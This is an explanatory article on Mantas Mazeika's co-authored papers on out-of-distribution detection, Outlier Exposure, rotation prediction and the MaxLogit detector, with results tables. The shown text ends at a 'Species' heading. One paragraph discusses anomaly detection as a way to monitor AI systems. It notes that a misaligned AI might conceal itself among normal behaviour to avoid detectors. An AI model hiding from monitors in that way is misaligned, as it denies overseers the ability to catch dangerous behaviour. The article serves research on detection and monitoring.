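# Mantas Mazeika's work on self-supervision for robustness and on large-scale out-of-distribution detection

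## Detecting unfamiliar inputs before mid-2019

Mantas Mazeika is a machine-learning researcher at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Two of the papers he co-authored concern the reliability of image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. Both deal with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means separating inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that do not. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) trains the classifier on a second task, predicting how an image has been rotated. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2022) proposes an OOD detector that uses the classifier's largest raw score, and introduces larger tests for such detectors.

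Dan Hendrycks is first author of both papers. Mazeika is second of four authors on the 2019 NeurIPS paper, where a footnote marks him and Saurav Kadavath as equal contributors. He is third of eight on the 2022 ICML paper, which marks Hendrycks and Steven Basart as equal contributors. Mazeika was at the University of Chicago when he first published on OOD detection and at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign by the time of the NeurIPS paper. He joined CAIS in 2024, according to CAIS's *Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). The panel advises the European AI Office on general-purpose models.

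### Why a classifier needs a detector

A classifier trained on photographs of cats, dogs and horses labels every image as one of those three animals, even a photograph of a teapot. New photographs of cats, dogs and horses are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same kind of data as the training set. The teapot is out-of-distribution (OOD) because its class never appeared in training. The classifier often assigns a high probability to the wrong label it gives such an image. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, described this as failing silently. Their example is a medical model that keeps making confident diagnoses in difficult cases that a doctor should review.

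A detector gives each input an anomaly score, which is higher for less familiar inputs. When the score passes a threshold, the system stops acting on the classifier's answer and can switch to a more cautious policy or ask a person. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, gives the examples of a robot that hands control to its operator and a medical system that passes the case to a doctor or asks for a new input because the first one was malformed.

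### The softmax baseline

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the largest of them, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as a sign of familiarity. The negative of the MSP then serves as the anomaly score. With made-up logits for the three-class example:

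| Input | | Cat | Dog | Horse | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | Logits | 5 | 2 | 1 | |
| | Probabilities | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 | −0.936 |
| Photograph of a teapot | Logits | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| | Probabilities | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 | −0.576 |

With a threshold of −0.8, the detector accepts the cat and flags the teapot. But if the teapot's "cat" logit were 4 instead of 2, its top probability would rise to 0.909 and the detector would miss it. The exponential in the softmax magnifies small differences between logits, which is how Hendrycks and Gimpel explain why softmax outputs so often look confident. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12, 9 and 8 would give exactly the same probabilities as 5, 2 and 1. This discards the overall level of the scores, which the later MaxLogit detector retains by using the largest logit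 directly.

When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%, so a high probability alone does not show that an input is a digit. The top probability can still help detect unfamiliar inputs because real digits tend to get even higher values. A detector should therefore be judged on how well its scores separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Accuracy is a poor measure of this because, when anomalies are rare, a detector that never flags anything is nearly always right.

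### Three measures of a detector

The first standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs correctly flagged against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random in-distribution input. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

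FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. A lower FPR95 is better.

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common anomalies are, but precision, the share of alarms that are correct, does. Suppose a detector has an FPR95 of 10% and receives 10,000 ordinary images. If it also receives 2,000 OOD images, it raises 1,900 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so its precision is 66%. If it receives only 20 OOD images, it raises 19 correct alarms and the same 1,000 false ones, and its precision drops to under 2%. AUPR, the area under the curve of precision against recall (the share of anomalies caught), reflects this change. A random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of anomalies in the test, so AUPR values from tests with different mixtures aren't comparable. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) calls for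 detectors with high recall and few false alarms because operators who get too many false warnings stop attending to them, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

The MSP did better on these measures than its crude design would suggest. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and got an AUROC of 95% against photographs of scenes and 97% against noise. Even the digit classifier reached 90% on the noise that it labelled so confidently. The MSP did worse when the unfamiliar inputs were close to the familiar ones. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* text, the AUROC was 80% on tweets but only 61% on weblogs, whose style is nearer to newswire.

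*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing how to evaluate detectors. Five years after the paper, the survey still rated the MSP as a hard baseline to beat.

### Outlier Exposure

The MSP comes from a network whose training included no outliers at all. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added some. Their method, Outlier Exposure (OE), trains the classifier on its usual labelled images and, at the same time, on a large collection of other images for which the right response is to favour no class. For a classifier with MSP scoring, the training loss is:

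loss = average of −log p(y | x) over labelled images + λ × average of H(U; p(· | x′)) over outliers

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the network gives the correct class y a high probability. In the second term, x′ is an outlier, U is the uniform distribution over the k classes, and H is the cross-entropy between U and the network's output, which equals the average of −log p(c | x′) over all classes c. H is smallest when every class gets probability 1/k. In the three-class example, H would be 2.40 for an outlier that received the cat photograph's probabilities, 1.22 for one that received the teapot's flatter probabilities, and 1.10, the minimum, for an even three-way split. Training therefore flattens the output on outliers, which lowers their MSP and raises their anomaly score. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

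Mazeika and his coauthors hoped the effect would carry over to kinds of outliers absent from training, and their experiments tested this. They briefly fine-tuned trained networks with OE, for ten epochs (passes through the training set) in most of the image experiments. For the smallest images, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removal of every image that also appears in the CIFAR datasets. For the larger images, they came from ImageNet-22K, a photograph collection with about 22,000 classes. The test anomalies came from other sources, including noise, synthetic blobs, textures and house numbers, and the team did no tuning on them. Earlier methods by Liang and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues had adjusted their settings for each kind of test anomaly, which made the test easier and less realistic.

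| Training data | Classes | AUROC, MSP → with OE | FPR95, MSP → with OE | AUPR, MSP → with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 98.0 → 100.0 | 6.3 → 0.1 | 91.1 → 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 89.3 → 97.8 | 34.9 → 9.5 | 59.2 → 90.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 73.1 → 87.9 | 62.7 → 38.5 | 30.1 → 58.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 64.9 → 92.2 | 66.3 → 14.0 | 27.2 → 79.3 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 365 | 66.5 → 90.6 | 63.5 → 28.2 | 33.1 → 71.0 |

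All values are percentages, averaged over the test anomalies, with one OOD image for every five in-distribution images. On CIFAR-10, false alarms fell by almost three quarters, while the classifier's error rate rose only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with OE from the start gave a lower error rate (4.26%) and a lower FPR95 (6.15%), but took longer.

OE also improved a different type of detector, the density estimator, which models how probable an image is under the training data. A density estimator trained on CIFAR-10 photographs rated images of house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 photographs, giving an AUROC of 15.8%, far worse than guessing. OE raised the AUROC to 75.8%.

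The method needs a dataset of outliers, and not every dataset works. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to ordinary training images, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at catching new anomalies. Outliers from an image generator also helped little. With them, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 37.3%, compared with 11.8% after further tuning with real outliers. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. About 50,000 of the 80 million images were nearly as good as the full set, whereas a CIFAR-10 classifier exposed to outliers from only ten classes reached an average AUPR of 78.5%, compared with 85.1% with thirty. In the text experiments, the outliers also had to resemble the training data enough that the network couldn't separate the two by some superficial cue. Web photographs easily meet these requirements, but someone building a detector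 for X-rays or factory sensors might have a harder time finding a suitable collection.

OE also sometimes helped little when the anomalies resembled the classifier's training images, a weakness hidden by the averages. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no classes but contain similar things, such as trucks in CIFAR-10 and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100. With a CIFAR-100 classifier and CIFAR-10 images as the anomalies, OE raised the AUROC only from 75.4% to 75.7%, and the AUPR fell. With a Places365 classifier and photographs of 69 other kinds of scene, the AUROC rose from 61.5% to 63.1%. OE helped more with a CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-100 anomalies, raising the AUROC from 87.9% to 93.3%, but these remained the hardest anomalies in the set to detect.

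In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) later argued that anomaly detection matters well beyond image classifiers. They count it as a core part of monitoring AI systems because it can warn operators of strange behaviour before it becomes dangerous. They hope that detectors could catch misuse, unexpected goals and perhaps deception by an AI system. They also list two points against Outlier Exposure (OE). Better detectors could help totalitarian governments entrench themselves, and ordinary supervised learning makes a better monitor for some dangerous behaviour. They reply to the second point that there will always be dangers nobody has examples of. That seems right, but the OE results only weakly support their broader hope for detectors. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect a misaligned AI to be actively concealed, and an AI that hides among normal behaviour is more like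 an input that differs slightly from familiar ones than one that is obviously different.

### The state of belief in early 2019

Most of the evidence at this point came from datasets with few classes and small images, such as CIFAR's 32-by-32-pixel images. Hendrycks and colleagues made this their main criticism of the field in the ICML paper, and *MOS* (2021), which proposes a detector for classifiers with many classes, opens with the same criticism. The OE experiments on Places365 were a partial exception. In hindsight, the OE paper's baseline results suggest that the MSP does worse with more classes: its AUROC was 98.0% and 89.3% on the two ten-class datasets, 73.1% with a hundred classes, and around 65% with two hundred or more. The test anomalies differed somewhat from dataset to dataset, so this does not prove that the number of classes caused the decline. An appendix to the OE paper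 also reports that scoring with the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution instead of the MSP helped most on datasets with many classes. But on small problems the MSP was hard to improve on, and it remained the default.

Near-distribution outliers were known to be hard to detect. In the NeurIPS paper, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that a detector needs a network that has learned more about the structure of its in-distribution images. A classifier can classify images using only a few distinctive features, such as a zebra's stripes, which an unfamiliar object may share.

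Self-supervised learning, in which the labels come from the data itself, was an unlikely way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Its appeal was that it reduced the need for human annotation, because a network could learn useful features from unlabelled images by predicting the relative position of two patches or restoring the colours of a photograph. Models trained this way were still less accurate than fully supervised ones, and research on them largely aimed to close that gap. When every training image already had a label, adding a self-supervised task barely changed accuracy, so anyone who looked only at accuracy had little reason to add one.

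## Rotation prediction for robustness and detection (NeurIPS 2019), and later tests

In their NeurIPS paper, Hendrycks and colleagues looked beyond accuracy on clean images to images altered by an attacker, images degraded by noise or weather, training sets with wrong labels, and unfamiliar images. They added a rotation prediction task, which Gidaris and colleagues had used in 2018 to learn from unlabelled photographs.

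### A second output for orientation

A classifier's last layer computes the logits from a vector of numbers, the image's features. Hendrycks and colleagues attached a second output layer, or head, that reads the same features. The network sees each training image turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the second head gives a probability to each angle. Its loss is:

rotation loss = average over the four angles r of −log q(r | x turned by r)

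Here q is the probability that the head gives to the correct angle. A head that splits its probability evenly has a loss of log 4, about 1.39, and a head that is certain and right has a loss of 0. The whole network then trains on:

loss = −log p(y | x) + 0.5 × rotation loss

Human labels enter only the first term. Both terms adjust the shared features, so the features have to carry orientation as well as class.

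Hendrycks and colleagues expected rotation prediction to help because orientation depends on shape. A zebra's stripes look much the same upside down, so the network needs something like the position of the legs to tell which way up the animal is. A network that has learned shape might then cope better when the texture is damaged. This is plausible, but they didn't measure shape and texture separately in any of their experiments. In the published NeurIPS reviews, two of the three reviewers asked why rotation in particular should work, and one was still unconvinced after reading the reply.

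### Attacks, corruptions and wrong labels

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In the main test, on CIFAR-10, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves each value a small step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, and pulls back any value that goes past the limit. Adversarial training, the standard defence, trains the network on images attacked this way.

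| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 84.2% | 44.8% |
| Adversarial, with rotation prediction | 83.5% | 50.4% |

A 100-step PGD attack gave the same figures, so 20 steps were probably enough to show the attack's full effect. Some defences only look strong because they disrupt the gradients that PGD follows, so Hendrycks and colleagues also tried SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients, and found no hidden weakness. Rotation prediction helped less when added to TRADES, a modified form of adversarial training. TRADES alone was about 6.6 points better than standard adversarial training, and rotation prediction added another 1.2.

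Later work suggests that rotation has no special role here. *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021) replaced it with a jigsaw task, in which the network identifies how the pieces of an image were shuffled, and got nearly the same robustness. There is less agreement about when to use the self-supervised task. *Adversarial Robustness* (2020) trained on the task first and then fine-tuned for classification, both under attack. This beat joint training with rotation prediction on all 12 kinds of attack absent from training, by 1.03 to 6.53 points. The 2021 paper found no significant benefit from such pre-training once the self-supervised task was also part of the main training.

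Shi and colleagues extended the idea in 2020 with a defence that adjusts each incoming image to lower a self-supervised loss before classifying it. They reported 51% accuracy under attack for one version. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) points out that in Shi and colleagues' tests, a one-step attack often did more damage than PGD, which takes many steps and should do at least as much. Their PGD attack was probably too weak, so the reported robustness is hard to trust.

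For the common-corruption test, Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with 19 kinds of non-adversarial damage, such as fog, blur and compression, each at five strengths. Rotation prediction raised average accuracy on the damaged images from 72.3% to 76.9%, and clean accuracy rose from 94.7% to 95.5%. Accuracy rose most on Gaussian noise (11.6 points) and glass blur (11.4) and fell slightly on JPEG compression.

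One reviewer had described the method as a kind of data augmentation, meaning that it simply supplies extra altered images. An ablation in the paper's appendix is evidence against this. Adding rotated images to the ordinary training set, without training the network to predict the angle, lowered accuracy on corrupted images to 63.7%. This is probably because augmentation trains the network to ignore orientation, whereas predicting the angle requires the network to track it.

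The wrong-label test replaced a share of the training labels with random ones, in eleven steps from none to all. Rotation prediction reduced average error from 27.4% to 21.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.6% to 47.4% on CIFAR-100. It also combined well with Gold Loss Correction, an earlier technique by Hendrycks, Mazeika and others that uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how the other labels were corrupted. On CIFAR-10, the two methods together had an error of 10.5% with 5% trusted labels, while Gold Loss Correction alone had an error of 11.6% with 10% trusted labels.

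This experiment used a different training procedure, though. The network trained for 100 epochs on rotation alone and then for only 40 on both tasks. With no wrong labels, it scored 1.3 points lower than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 points lower on CIFAR-100. Longer fine-tuning closes that gap but lets the network memorise wrong labels, so some of the robustness gain may come from stopping early.

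### Detecting unfamiliar images with a ten-class model

For OOD detection, the second head is useful at test time too. If the network has learned what upright horses and trucks look like, it should be worse at judging the orientation of things it has never seen. Hendrycks and colleagues turn each test image to all four angles and add the rotation loss to a measure of the classifier's confidence. They print the score as:

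KL(U ‖ p) + rotation loss

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution U to the classifier's output p. For k classes it works out as:

KL(U ‖ p) = average over classes c of log((1/k) / p(c | x)) = H(U; p) − log k

H is the cross-entropy used in Outlier Exposure (OE). The divergence is zero when every class gets the same probability, and it grows as the classifier becomes more confident. High confidence is a sign of a familiar image, but a high rotation loss is a sign of an unfamiliar one, so the two printed terms point in opposite directions. For an anomaly score, the first needs a minus sign:

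anomaly score = −KL(U ‖ p) + rotation loss

The cat and teapot from the earlier three-class example have divergences of 1.30 and 0.12. If their rotation losses are 0.10 and 0.80, the printed formula gives scores of 1.40 for the cat and 0.92 for the teapot, which wrongly ranks the cat as more anomalous. The corrected formula gives −1.20 and 0.68, which ranks the teapot as more anomalous, as it should.

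The missing sign is almost certainly a slip in the write-up. The authors compare the divergence to the MSP, which measures confidence. The divergence can also be large. For example, a ten-class prediction with 99.9% on one class and the rest spread evenly has a divergence of 5.9, far more than the 1.39 that a rotation head contributes when it guesses evenly. The printed formula would therefore tend to rank images backwards, which doesn't match the reported results.

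| OOD images (CIFAR-10 classifier) | AUROC, MSP → rotation | FPR95, MSP → rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 87.9 → 97.4 | 45.4 → 8.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 91.9 → 98.9 | 25.7 → 2.7 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 88.5 → 93.2 | 39.5 → 28.7 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 87.7 → 92.2 | 46.0 → 38.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2 → 90.9 | 45.9 → 44.9 |
| Mean, including three kinds of synthetic image | 91.4 → 96.2 | 28.7 → 16.0 |

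All values are percentages. The abstract emphasizes the benefit for difficult outliers close to the training data, but this experiment shows the reverse pattern. Textures and house numbers became easy to catch. With CIFAR-100, the set most like the training images, the AUROC improved, but catching 95% of the outliers still meant flagging almost half of the ordinary images.

The cause of the gains is hard to identify for two reasons. The comparison changes the training and the score together, so it doesn't separate the effect of better features from the effect of using the rotation head in the score. The printed training loss also gives the rotation term eight times the weight it had in the robustness experiments, because it adds the four rotation losses at full weight instead of averaging them and halving the result.

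Another reviewer objected that the experiments test detection, although the title refers to improved uncertainty. Detection only requires ranking images correctly, but a good uncertainty estimate should also match how often the model errs. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci (2022) set out to measure this match in *Benchmark for Uncertainty & Robustness in Self-Supervised Learning*, because most comparisons of self-supervised methods looked only at accuracy.

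### Learning from a single class

The stronger evidence for near outliers came from one-class detection, where the model trains on one class, such as horses, and has to flag everything else. With only one class there is no softmax confidence to use, but an image still has an orientation. Hendrycks and colleagues turned each image to four angles and shifted it by −8, 0 or 8 pixels vertically and horizontally, which makes 36 versions. Three heads predicted the rotation and the two shifts. The sum of the probabilities given to the correct answers measures familiarity, so its negative is the anomaly score. (The printed formula lacks this minus sign too.)

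On CIFAR-10, with each class in turn treated as the familiar one, the paper's transformation-prediction method had a mean AUROC of 90.1%. An earlier method by Golan and El-Yaniv, which also predicted transformations, reached 82.3%. A classifier trained to separate the familiar class from OE's outliers reached 87.3%, and combining OE with transformation prediction gave 95.6%. Results varied by class. Transformation prediction reached 96.9% on automobiles but 77.5% on airplanes, where the outlier-trained classifier reached 87.6%.

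Mazeika and his co-authors then built a harder test from 30 ImageNet classes, collecting 50 extra test images for each. Rotation prediction alone reached 65.3%. The score rose to 85.7% when they added a self-attention module, which helps the network compare distant parts of an image, along with shifts and a task of detecting resized images. The outlier-trained classifier scored only 56.1%. They concluded that self-supervision could beat full supervision.

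Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) contradicted that conclusion in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*. They trained the same kind of classifier with the same outlier collection and got 97.5%, compared with the original 56.1%. The original score was barely better than guessing, which is odd for a method that had done so well on larger problems a year earlier. On CIFAR-10 they got 95.8% instead of 87.3%. They could not say why the original baseline did so badly, because its code was not public. The repository that Hendrycks and colleagues released contains the ImageNet data and, according to its README, "some code". The original training batches may have been unbalanced. With 1,300 images of the familiar class and a vastly larger outlier collection, a batch drawn in proportion would contain hardly any familiar images. Ruff and colleagues put equal numbers of each in every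 batch.

They also found that the classifier needed very few outliers. With 64 random ImageNet-22K images, it beat the 85.7% of transformation prediction. Even a classifier trained only to tell automobiles from beavers was competitive at detecting things that are not automobiles. They attribute this to natural photographs containing patterns at many scales, so that a single image provides many examples of what the familiar class does not look like. When they blurred the outliers, removing the fine detail, performance dropped quickly.

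The result depends on having the right kind of outliers. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the work, tested detectors on factory photographs in which the anomalies are defects, such as a damaged screw. Detectors trained with random web images as outliers reached about 70% at best, while the leading method for that dataset scored around 99%. The NeurIPS paper's comparison with supervised training fails on its own two benchmarks, but the paper's results still support the narrower claim that predicting transformations improved on earlier detectors that use no outliers.

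### Later self-supervised detectors

The choice of self-supervised task mattered much more for one-class detection than for adversarial attacks. In the NeurIPS experiments on CIFAR-10, plain rotation prediction scored 83.3%, while two other self-supervised methods, Deep InfoMax and Invariant Information Clustering, scored only 57.9% and 67.4%. The clustering method trains the network to give the same output however an image is turned or skewed. Its weak result is consistent with the augmentation experiment, where teaching the network to ignore orientation also hurt performance, although the methods differ in other ways.

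The best-known successor, *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), builds on the same idea using contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two lightly altered copies of one image and different features to other images. CSI counts strongly altered copies, such as rotated ones, as different images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes CSI as treating each such copy as OOD relative to the original. The network also learns to predict which alteration was applied, much as in the NeurIPS paper. At test time, CSI classes an image as familiar if the network predicts its alterations with high confidence and its features lie close to those of a training image.

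CSI improved on earlier results without using outliers, and Liznerski and colleagues then needed about 256 random outliers to beat it on ImageNet. They also tested CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, with no further training, by checking whether an image matched "a photo of a" followed by the class name better than it matched "a photo of something".

| One-class detector | Uses outliers | CIFAR-10 | 30 ImageNet classes |
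|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation prediction, Hendrycks and colleagues | No | 90.1 | 85.7 |
| CSI, Tack and colleagues | No | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| Outlier-trained classifier, as first reported | Yes | 87.3 | 56.1 |
| Outlier-trained classifier, re-run by Ruff and colleagues | Yes | 95.8 | 97.5 |
| CLIP without further training, Liznerski and colleagues | No | 98.5 | 99.9 |

The values are mean AUROCs in per cent. CLIP nearly solves both benchmarks, but its training data probably included pictures of all these objects, so the test no longer involves unfamiliar things. Liznerski and colleagues raise this concern themselves and partly answer it by citing a finding by CLIP's developers that removing overlapping training images hardly changed its performance on average.

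Rotation prediction is also limited because some objects have no right way up, including the soccer balls and manhole covers among the 30 ImageNet classes. Later researchers have tried tasks without this problem. On the model page for MOODv2, a later detector, JingyaoLi favours pre-training a network to reconstruct images, arguing that recognition tasks let it rely on shortcuts. This is similar to the zebra argument, but the proposed remedy is different.

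### A thousand classes

Hendrycks, Mazeika and their coauthors reported the most awkward result for rotation prediction themselves, in an appendix to the ICML paper. They trained a classifier for all 1,000 ImageNet classes with the rotation task added. Its AUROC was 59.1% with the MSP and 73.6% with MaxLogit, which uses the largest logit. The same kind of network without rotation prediction averaged 85.2% and 87.2%. They concluded that the method did not scale straightforwardly.

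An independent test was kinder. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared about 40 methods under common conditions and split the OOD images into near (hard) and far (easy) groups. These are the AUROCs for the near group:

| Training data | MSP | Rotation prediction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 76.4 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.3 | 81.6 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.0 | 76.5 |

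The CIFAR-10 result supports the original claim about near outliers better than the original ten-class experiment did, but it holds only on CIFAR-10. With 100 or 200 classes, rotation prediction did worse than the simple baseline on near outliers, and with 1,000 it made almost no difference. It still helped with far outliers on ImageNet, raising the AUROC from 90.1% to 92.6% with 200 classes and from 85.2% to 90.0% with 1,000. CSI's classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 61.6%, compared with 77.3% for ordinary training, and Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing power to run it on ImageNet.

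The collapse in the ICML appendix is therefore not inevitable. Zhang and colleagues added the rotation task by briefly fine-tuning a finished ImageNet classifier, which may have preserved what the classifier had already learned. The ICML figures also use only the class outputs and leave the rotation loss out of the score. But even the better result gives little reason to use rotation prediction at this scale, because MaxLogit scored almost the same on the same 1,000-class test with no extra training (76.5% on near outliers and 89.6% on far ones).

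## The maximum logit for classifiers with many classes (ICML 2022), and later tests

The ICML paper began in November 2019 as a preprint on segmentation, the task of assigning a class to each pixel of an image. Hendrycks and colleagues later extended it to whole photographs and, for the 2022 version, added Species, a large set of images of animals, plants, fungi and microbes for testing detectors.

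### How similar classes mislead the MSP

Many of ImageNet's thousand classes look similar, unlike CIFAR-10's ten. A classifier can have strong evidence that a photograph shows a dog but little evidence about which of three similar breeds it is. The softmax then splits the probability between the breeds, so the MSP is low. Hendrycks and colleagues saw this as the MSP's main fault on large problems, because a low value can mean that the image is unfamiliar or only that its exact class is hard to determine. They proposed MaxLogit, which uses the negative of the largest logit as the anomaly score.

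Suppose a classifier has five classes, and the first three are similar breeds of dog:

| Image | Logits | Anomaly score, MSP | Anomaly score, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog of uncertain breed (familiar) | 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 | −0.33 | −10 |
| Unfamiliar object | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | −0.83 | −4 |

The MSP ranks the dog as more anomalous than the unfamiliar object. MaxLogit ranks them correctly because the dog's other two logits of 10 don't reduce its maximum logit.

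Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that the maximum logit, a very simple score that had made almost no difference on small problems, is a strong baseline on large ones. They did not present it as a mathematical advance.

### What the largest logit adds

Write z_c for the logit of class c and m for the largest logit. The softmax formula then gives, with the sum running over all classes:

log MSP = m − log Σ e^(z_c)

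The last term, the log-sum-exp, measures the overall level of the logits. It is 11.10 for the dog and 4.18 for the unfamiliar object, which makes log MSP −1.10 and −0.18. Rearranging the equation gives:

m = log MSP + log Σ e^(z_c)

So the largest logit combines the classifier's confidence with the overall level of its logits. In the example, the dog's logits are higher overall, which outweighs the classifier's lower confidence.

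The trouble is that the training loss does not fix this level. The loss for an image of class y is:

−log p(y | x) = log Σ e^(z_c) − z_y

Adding a constant to every logit raises both terms on the right by that constant, so the loss stays the same. If the dog's logits were all 7 lower, at 3, 3, 3, −7 and −7, its probabilities and loss would be unchanged. But its MaxLogit score would be −3, and MaxLogit would wrongly rank it as stranger than the unfamiliar object. Adding the same constant for every image would not change the ranking, but the constant can also differ between images without affecting the loss.

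Ordinary training tends to anchor the logits in another way, through weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Weight decay shrinks any component that the weights of all classes share, because that component increases the penalty without reducing the loss. As a result, the average logit varies little between images. If both sets of logits in the example are centred on zero, the largest are 4 for the dog and 2.4 for the unfamiliar object, and MaxLogit still ranks them correctly. This effect depends on the training settings, so MaxLogit may not work equally well on every network.

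### Results on ImageNet and Places365

On CIFAR-10, MaxLogit raised the average AUROC from 90.08% to 90.22%, a gain of only 0.14 points. Hendrycks and colleagues then tested networks trained on ImageNet-1K, with its 1,000 object classes, and on Places365. These are the AUROCs from their appendix, along with those of KL matching, a second detector that they developed:

| Training data | OOD images | MSP | MaxLogit | KL matching |
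|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| | Black-and-white-type (Rademacher) noise | 89 | 98 | 93 |
| | Synthetic blobs | 80 | 79 | 99 |
| | Textures | 80 | 87 | 85 |
| | LSUN (scenes) | 75 | 77 | 79 |
| | Places365 (scenes) | 79 | 83 | 79 |
| Places365 | Gaussian noise | 93 | 96 | 93 |
| | Rademacher noise | 89 | 93 | 100 |
| | Synthetic blobs | 72 | 98 | 93 |
| | Textures | 65 | 79 | 79 |
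| | Places69 (other scenes) | 61 | 64 | 65 |

The paper's two tables give different MSP averages for ImageNet, 84.6% and 85.2%. The six figures above average 83.8%, or 84.6% without the blobs. The MaxLogit average of 87.2% includes the blobs, so the main table compares averages over different sets.

MaxLogit did better overall, but much of the gain came from synthetic images. On Places365, the average rose by about 10 points, more than half of it from the blobs. On Places69, the photographs most like the training data, AUROC rose by 3 points and FPR95 worsened slightly, from 88% to 89%. For the ImageNet network, the gains on scene photographs were 2 and 4 points.

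Other detectors worked less well at this scale. A method by DeVries and Taylor, which trains a separate output to estimate confidence, averaged 76.9% on ImageNet but only 31.1% on Places365, which is far worse than guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of each training class, but the calculation repeatedly failed with 1,000 classes.

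KL matching tackles the split between similar classes without using the level of the logits. For each class, it averages the softmax outputs of all validation images that the classifier assigns to that class. The result is a template of how the probability usually falls. For a new image, the anomaly score is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from its softmax output to any template:

anomaly score = min over classes k of KL(p(· | x) ‖ d_k)

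Here d_k is the template for class k. If the three breeds all had the template (0.32, 0.32, 0.32, 0.02, 0.02), the dog's divergence from it would be 0.04 and the unfamiliar object's 0.69. The three-way split would no longer make the dog look anomalous, because the classifier usually splits its probability this way for these breeds.

KL matching had a higher mean AUROC than MaxLogit on ImageNet, 88.7% against 87.2%, and the two tied at 85.8% on Places365. The ImageNet lead came entirely from the blobs, without which MaxLogit would be ahead by about 2 points. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred MaxLogit because it needs no validation images. Still, KL matching is useful evidence for their diagnosis because it uses only the softmax probabilities, so its gains can't come from the level of the logits.

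### Images with several labels

A multi-label classifier can assign several labels to one photograph, such as person, bicycle and dog. It converts each logit to a probability separately, using a sigmoid function, so the probabilities need not sum to one. Here the training loss does fix the level of the logits, because raising all of them would raise every class's probability.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained such classifiers on PASCAL VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday scenes. They took OOD images from 20 classes in ImageNet-21K, another name for the ImageNet-22K collection used in Outlier Exposure. These included dolphins, croissants and bamboo, none of which is a class in either training set.

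| Training data | AUROC, MSP → MaxLogit | FPR95, MSP → MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 74.2 → 90.9 | 82.3 → 35.6 |
| COCO | 70.7 → 90.3 | 81.8 → 40.4 |

These are the paper's largest gains on real photographs, but the MSP is a weak baseline here. To compute it, the team had to apply a softmax to the logits of a network that was not trained with one. A picture with both a person and a dog then gets a low MSP because the softmax splits the probability between two familiar classes. MaxLogit ranks images in the same order as the highest single-class probability, which is the obvious score for a multi-label classifier. MaxLogit also beat the local outlier factor (68.4% and 70.2%), an older method that compares how densely images cluster in the network's features.

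### Species

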